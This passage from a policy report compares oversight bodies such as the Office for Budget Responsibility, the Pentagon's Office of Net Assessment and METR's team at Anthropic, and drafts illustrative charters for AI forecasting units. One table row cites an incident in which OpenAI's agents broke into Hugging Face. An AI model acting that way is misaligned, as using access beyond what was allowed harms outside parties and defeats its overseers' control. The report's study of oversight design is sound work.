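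The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the Office for Budget Responsibility "complete discretion" over how it does its main job. The Treasury can give guidance about timing but not methods. The office has a right to any government information it reasonably needs, and can require the officials who hold the information to explain it, since a spreadsheet may be hard to understand without help from the person who built it. This right covers only information held by ministers and departments, so a similar clause in an AI unit's charter would not give the unit access to a private laboratory's records.

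The office must publish its reports, lay them before Parliament and send the Treasury a copy. It must also assess each year how accurate its earlier forecasts were. None of the American offices described so far appears to have had such a duty.

The Chancellor appoints the chair and two other senior members for five years, and nobody can serve more than two terms. The Chancellor needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss them. A schedule to the Act lists the grounds for dismissal, such as misconduct or long absence, and they do not include making an unwelcome forecast. At least once every five years, the office's non-executive members must appoint an outside reviewer of its reports. The office's funding is much less protected, since the Treasury may pay it whatever the Treasury considers appropriate.

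Parliament can also change the office's duties. A 2024 law strengthened its position by requiring an OBR assessment of major tax and spending announcements, with some exceptions, so a Chancellor cannot normally avoid an assessment by failing to ask for one. The original law required the office to judge at least twice a year whether the government was meeting its main budget target, and a 2026 law reduced this to once a year, the OBR explains.

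In November 2025 outsiders gained access to one of the Office for Budget Responsibility's forecasts before publication, and the office's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned. An inquiry began soon afterwards, followed by the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). MPs rejected fundamental changes to the office's position or independence, according to the committee's *Don't shoot the messenger*. They recommended an additional ten-year forecast and asked the government to make time for Parliament to debate the office's 50-year forecasts. Even a respected forecaster with a legal right to publish may have trouble getting politicians to discuss its long-range work.

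### Six bodies side by side

The table compares these two offices with four bodies from earlier sections, using the six design features.

| Body | Reporting line | Head's appointment and tenure | Money | Topics | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment, before 2025 | Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense | Two permanent directors in 51 years | Defence budget | Secretary's requests and its own ideas | Department's secret programmes | Mostly secret |
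| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress, through a board from both parties | Board chose the director for up to six years and could dismiss earlier | Congress | Requests from committees and the board, and some of its own | Agencies had to supply information | Mostly public |
| Operational test office | Secretary and Deputy Secretary, with a yearly report to Congress | President, with Senate consent; reasons for dismissal go to Congress | Separate statement in the President's budget | Weapons testing | All department records the director considers necessary | Yearly report, with a version free of secrets |
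| Office for Budget Responsibility | Parliament, with copies to the Treasury | Chancellor, with a committee's consent; five years, at most twice | Whatever the Treasury considers appropriate | Public finances under present policy | All government information it reasonably needs | All reports under its main duty |
| Pentagon AI futures committee | Deputy Secretary, who reports to Congress | Senior officials serve because of their posts; authority ends in 2027 | None of its own | AI questions listed in the law | Whatever members' offices hold | One report, with a secret annex |
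| METR's team at Anthropic | The company and the public | METR's employees, at the company's invitation | A separate non-profit organisation | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Much like that of the company's risk staff | METR decides, except in narrow agreed categories |

None of the four government offices controls its own money. A separate statement in the budget lets outsiders notice a cut but does not prevent it. The OBR has the strongest protection against dismissal, because the Chancellor can remove its chair only for an acceptable reason and with MPs' consent. METR has the closest view of unreleased AI models, but no law guarantees that it will keep that view.

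### Proposals for new offices

Chilukuri's case for an Office of Technology Net Assessment begins with America's lost chip factories and also covers Chinese firms' lead in building 5G networks and China's investment in biotechnology. The office would combine public information about American companies, workers and laboratories with secret intelligence about foreign ones. In 2023 the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimously approved a bill to create the office, but Congress had not passed it by February 2024, when Chilukuri wrote. Chilukuri suggested that the White House could set up the office itself, which would be faster, although the next president could close it just as quickly.

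Chilukuri may have been describing the Office of Global Competition Analysis under another name. That office would also compare American and foreign technology, and a bipartisan group of senators also proposed it in 2023. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Establish the Office of Global Competition Analysis and Include Foresight Capabilities* says the 2023 bill did not become law, and no office of either name appears to exist yet. The commission wants Congress to revive the bill and add a forecasting platform for the thousands of government scientists who work on new technologies. The IARPA tournaments give some reason to expect such a platform to produce useful short-range forecasts, particularly if the scientists get training and discuss their reasons.

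In *The American Technology Leadership Act*, Senators Bennet, Sasse and Warner describe a version of the competition office whose priorities would be set jointly by three White House bodies, leaving it little freedom to study what nobody had asked about. Its staff would come from the Commerce, Treasury and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies. They would know their home agencies well but, like the analysts lent to the CIA's Red Cell, might hesitate to criticise them. The senators also want the office to help determine the right policy response, which would give it a policy to defend.

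The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes building on the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wants Congress to give the centre $50 million to $100 million a year and a permanent legal basis. One of the centre's four roles would be to serve as a "frontier analysis unit". In that role, it would receive voluntary, confidential reports from AI companies about where the technology is heading, and send a quarterly report to the national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and congressional leaders.

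A quarterly report suits the speed of AI better than an annual one, and its many readers would make it harder for one official to suppress a finding. But companies could slant their own reports, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, because nobody could check them. The centre would also be the "front door" for companies seeking help, including deregulation. Staff who help companies win the AI race will find it hard to report that the race is going badly for the public.

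The institute argues that a small team could have foreseen AI's demand for electricity years earlier by extending trends in computing power. That is plausible for something that changes as slowly as electricity supply. But in hindsight people remember the trends that continued, so the institute would have to count the ones that stopped before claiming that "straight lines on graphs" could have shown Americans the future.

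The institute also wants Congress to authorise the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio created in 2025 to anticipate how rivals might use new technology as a weapon. The bureau has no law of its own, and the testing centre does not appear to have received the funding or legal basis the institute recommends.

Representative Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) goes furthest towards preparing for AGI. It would have the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer lead an "AGI Preparedness Initiative". An analytical cell would continuously follow the progress of China and other rivals, assess their military AI at least once a year and judge whether American export controls were working. The initiative would also run war games, plan for emergencies and study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself.

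The officer in charge also coordinates the Pentagon's efforts to put AI into use, and would write the benchmarks that the Secretary of Defense uses to report the officer's progress to Congress. The cell would have no separate route to the Secretary. It would assess rivals' AI in more detail than America's, so its work would be only half of a net assessment. The amendment is better on expertise, as it would require at least half the initiative's technical staff to have graduate-level training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and would let staff spend 90 days or more working in leading laboratories.

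Harrigan drafted the amendment in June 2026 for the House's annual defence bill. It would become law only if the House adopted it, the Senate accepted it and the President signed the bill. It is unclear whether the House adopted it.

### Secrecy against scoring

A unit that publishes its forecasts may reveal a weakness to a rival or frighten investors, but if it keeps them all secret, nobody can use its record to judge whether to believe the next one. The unit could give its secret forecasts to an official auditor on the day it makes them. Reviewers with security clearances would score the forecasts when they came due, and the auditor would publish the results without revealing the forecast questions.

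Outsiders would also need to know how hard the questions were. A common measure of skill is 1 − B/R, where B is the unit's average Brier score and R is the score from a simple rule, such as giving every event a probability equal to the share of events that happened. A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts and 0 means no improvement on the rule. Canada's intelligence analysts had a Brier score of 0.074, against 0.240 for that rule, so their skill was 1 − 0.074/0.240, or about 0.69. A rival government would learn very little from that number. However, the auditor should write some of the questions, because a unit could otherwise improve its score by choosing easy ones.

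### Closeness against distance

Kent worried about advisers who share the leader's hopes, and Gates worried about advisers who do not know what the leader is deciding. A charter can address both concerns by letting the unit's director attend the leader's meetings while giving someone else a say in whether the director keeps the job. The OBR works somewhat like this. It shares economic models with the Treasury and depends on officials' information, but the Chancellor cannot dismiss its chair unilaterally. However, an error in a shared model will mislead both institutions, so an AI unit should have at least one method of its own for its most important forecasts.

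The OBR also stays out of politics by forecasting only under present policy, as the law forbids it to consider the effects of alternatives. An AI unit with the same rule could tell a prime minister that the chance of a major AI-assisted attack on hospitals by 2030 was 30 percent, but not whether a proposed security law would reduce it to 28 percent or to 10. The unit could instead publish its forecast under present policy, so that others could criticise its assumptions, and privately compare alternatives to help the leader decide.

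### Long tenure against renewal

A fixed five-year term avoids tenures as long as Andrew Marshall's 41 years or as short as the three months Chris Fall spent running the American AI testing centre. Staggered terms offer less protection than they seem to, because a leader who stays for four years will replace at least two of three members if each serves five years and one leaves every 20 months. MPs' consent therefore protects the OBR's members more than their terms do.

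Technical staff need to change more often than the director because their knowledge goes out of date faster. In a unit of twelve, replacing two or three people a year with recent laboratory employees would keep the unit's knowledge current while preserving its institutional memory. The America First Policy Institute reports that median pay for software engineers in the AI industry exceeds $500,000, about twice the highest normal federal salary, so few of them are likely to stay long anyway. But analysts who hope to return to a laboratory have a reason to assess it leniently. Barring analysts from assessing their last employer, or from joining a company within a year of assessing it, would reduce this problem but make hiring harder.

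### Access to secrets against independence

A unit that a company can expel has a reason to write mild reports. Suppose a year of access lets the unit find two serious problems, and a blunt report would raise the chance of losing next year's access from 10 percent to 60 percent. After a blunt report, the unit would then find, on average, one fewer serious problem next year. Even a conscientious director might soften a report if the blunt version would do less good than finding that problem.

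A legal right of access removes this problem, and the OBR and the test office both have one over government records. None of the proposals above includes a comparable right over AI laboratories. Until a government has one, its unit can ask for access agreements that last at least two years and that the company cannot end early because of a finding. Access to several laboratories would also help, because a unit that lost access to one would still have the others.

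### Illustrative terms for a government unit

The following terms are an illustration, not an existing charter. They would suit a unit of twelve people that serves a head of government.

| Subject | Illustrative term | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Assess how AI will develop over two to ten years, and how the outlook would change under policies the leader is considering. Run no programmes and recommend no policy | The Office of Net Assessment gained a stake in China's threat when it championed a war plan. The OBR cannot compare alternative policies |
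| Reporting line | The director delivers findings to the leader. Nobody may edit, delay or block them, and a log records who received each one | Advice models show that an expert intermediary with a stake can do great harm. Israel's leaders dispute what warnings reached them in 2023 |
| Director | The leader appoints, with a legislative committee's consent, for five years and at most twice. Dismissal needs a listed reason and the committee's consent | The OBR has these terms, and MPs defended its independence after a serious failure |
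| Staff and money | The law sets a minimum of twelve posts and $15 million a year | "Sufficient" staff at the test office fell from 89 civilian posts to 30 |
| Topics | The unit keeps a third of its time for questions nobody has asked | Marshall funded research on China some twenty years before it became a main concern. No study supports the exact share |
| Access | All relevant government information, with explanations from officials, and a legal right to specified laboratory records | The OBR and the test office have rights over government records. AI testers still depend on companies' consent |
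| Scoring | At least fifty forecasts a year that come due within twelve months, scored by outsiders | Canada showed that outside experts can score intelligence forecasts. Nobody has calculated the Office of Net Assessment's success rate |
| Publication | A yearly public summary and a list of secret assessments by date and general subject | The test office must give Congress a version of its report without secrets |

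If each employee costs $400,000 a year, a staff of twelve costs $4.8 million, which leaves about $10 million for outside research and computing. The staff might consist of a director, four AI researchers, two security specialists, two economists, two experts on foreign governments and one person who keeps the forecasts and their scores. They should write down their estimates before discussing them. At least one of the AI researchers should sincerely expect slower progress than the others.

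The minimum budget protects the unit from the leader, but a legislature can still withhold the money, as Congress did to the Office of Technology Assessment. Hiring is the more immediate problem. The unit could borrow a few people from the national testing institute so that its first assessment does not have to wait a year.

### Illustrative terms for a laboratory unit

A laboratory unit could be smaller, perhaps six people, because it would not have to track foreign governments or the whole economy. These terms are also illustrative.

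| Subject | Illustrative term | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | The chief executive and the board's independent directors receive the same text on the same day | Until 1989, the test office's statute required Congress to get the same reports as the Secretary. Seven banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in 2008, but that is a tiny sample |
| Head | The board appoints for four years. Only independent directors can dismiss, and they must explain why to the outside evaluators | The President must give Congress reasons for removing the test director. Outsiders cannot check why OpenAI fired three safety researchers |
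| Pay | A fixed salary in cash, with no company shares or bonuses for releasing models | Prendergast's model suggests that performance pay can encourage staff to agree with their supervisor |
| Access | Direct access to all alarms, incident logs and training records | OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem 46 days before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody combined the warnings in time |
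| Regular work | Estimate when each premise in the company's safety reports will stop being true. Check a random sample of requests for computing power | METR finished one review after Anthropic had announced a newer system. Random checks are untested, but the company could measure their effect |
| Major decisions | The largest training runs wait up to ten working days for the unit's assessment | CBS News reports that American weapons need the test office's sign-off before full production |
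| Outsiders | Embedded evaluators can read the unit's reports and speak to its staff in private, with written permission | Anthropic let METR see an internal team's draft review in 2025 |

Some of these terms are easy for the company to meet. Giving the directors and the chief executive the same text takes no extra work, and the unit can read existing logs without slowing anyone down. The board should still expect some resistance to private conversations with evaluators, because the company will worry about its trade secrets. The company can keep customer data and the design of its models out of these conversations, as Anthropic has done with METR, and still let staff discuss their worries about safety.

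The waiting period gives the unit influence but not a veto, since the run can go ahead after ten days even if the unit objects. Managers have more reason to evade this term than any other. Just as the armed services might escape testing by moving weapons to the fast track, a research team could escape the waiting period by splitting one large training run into two that each fall below the limit. The rule should therefore apply to all the computing power that goes into a model, including later rounds of training. The unit would need the computing records to see when a team was approaching the limit.
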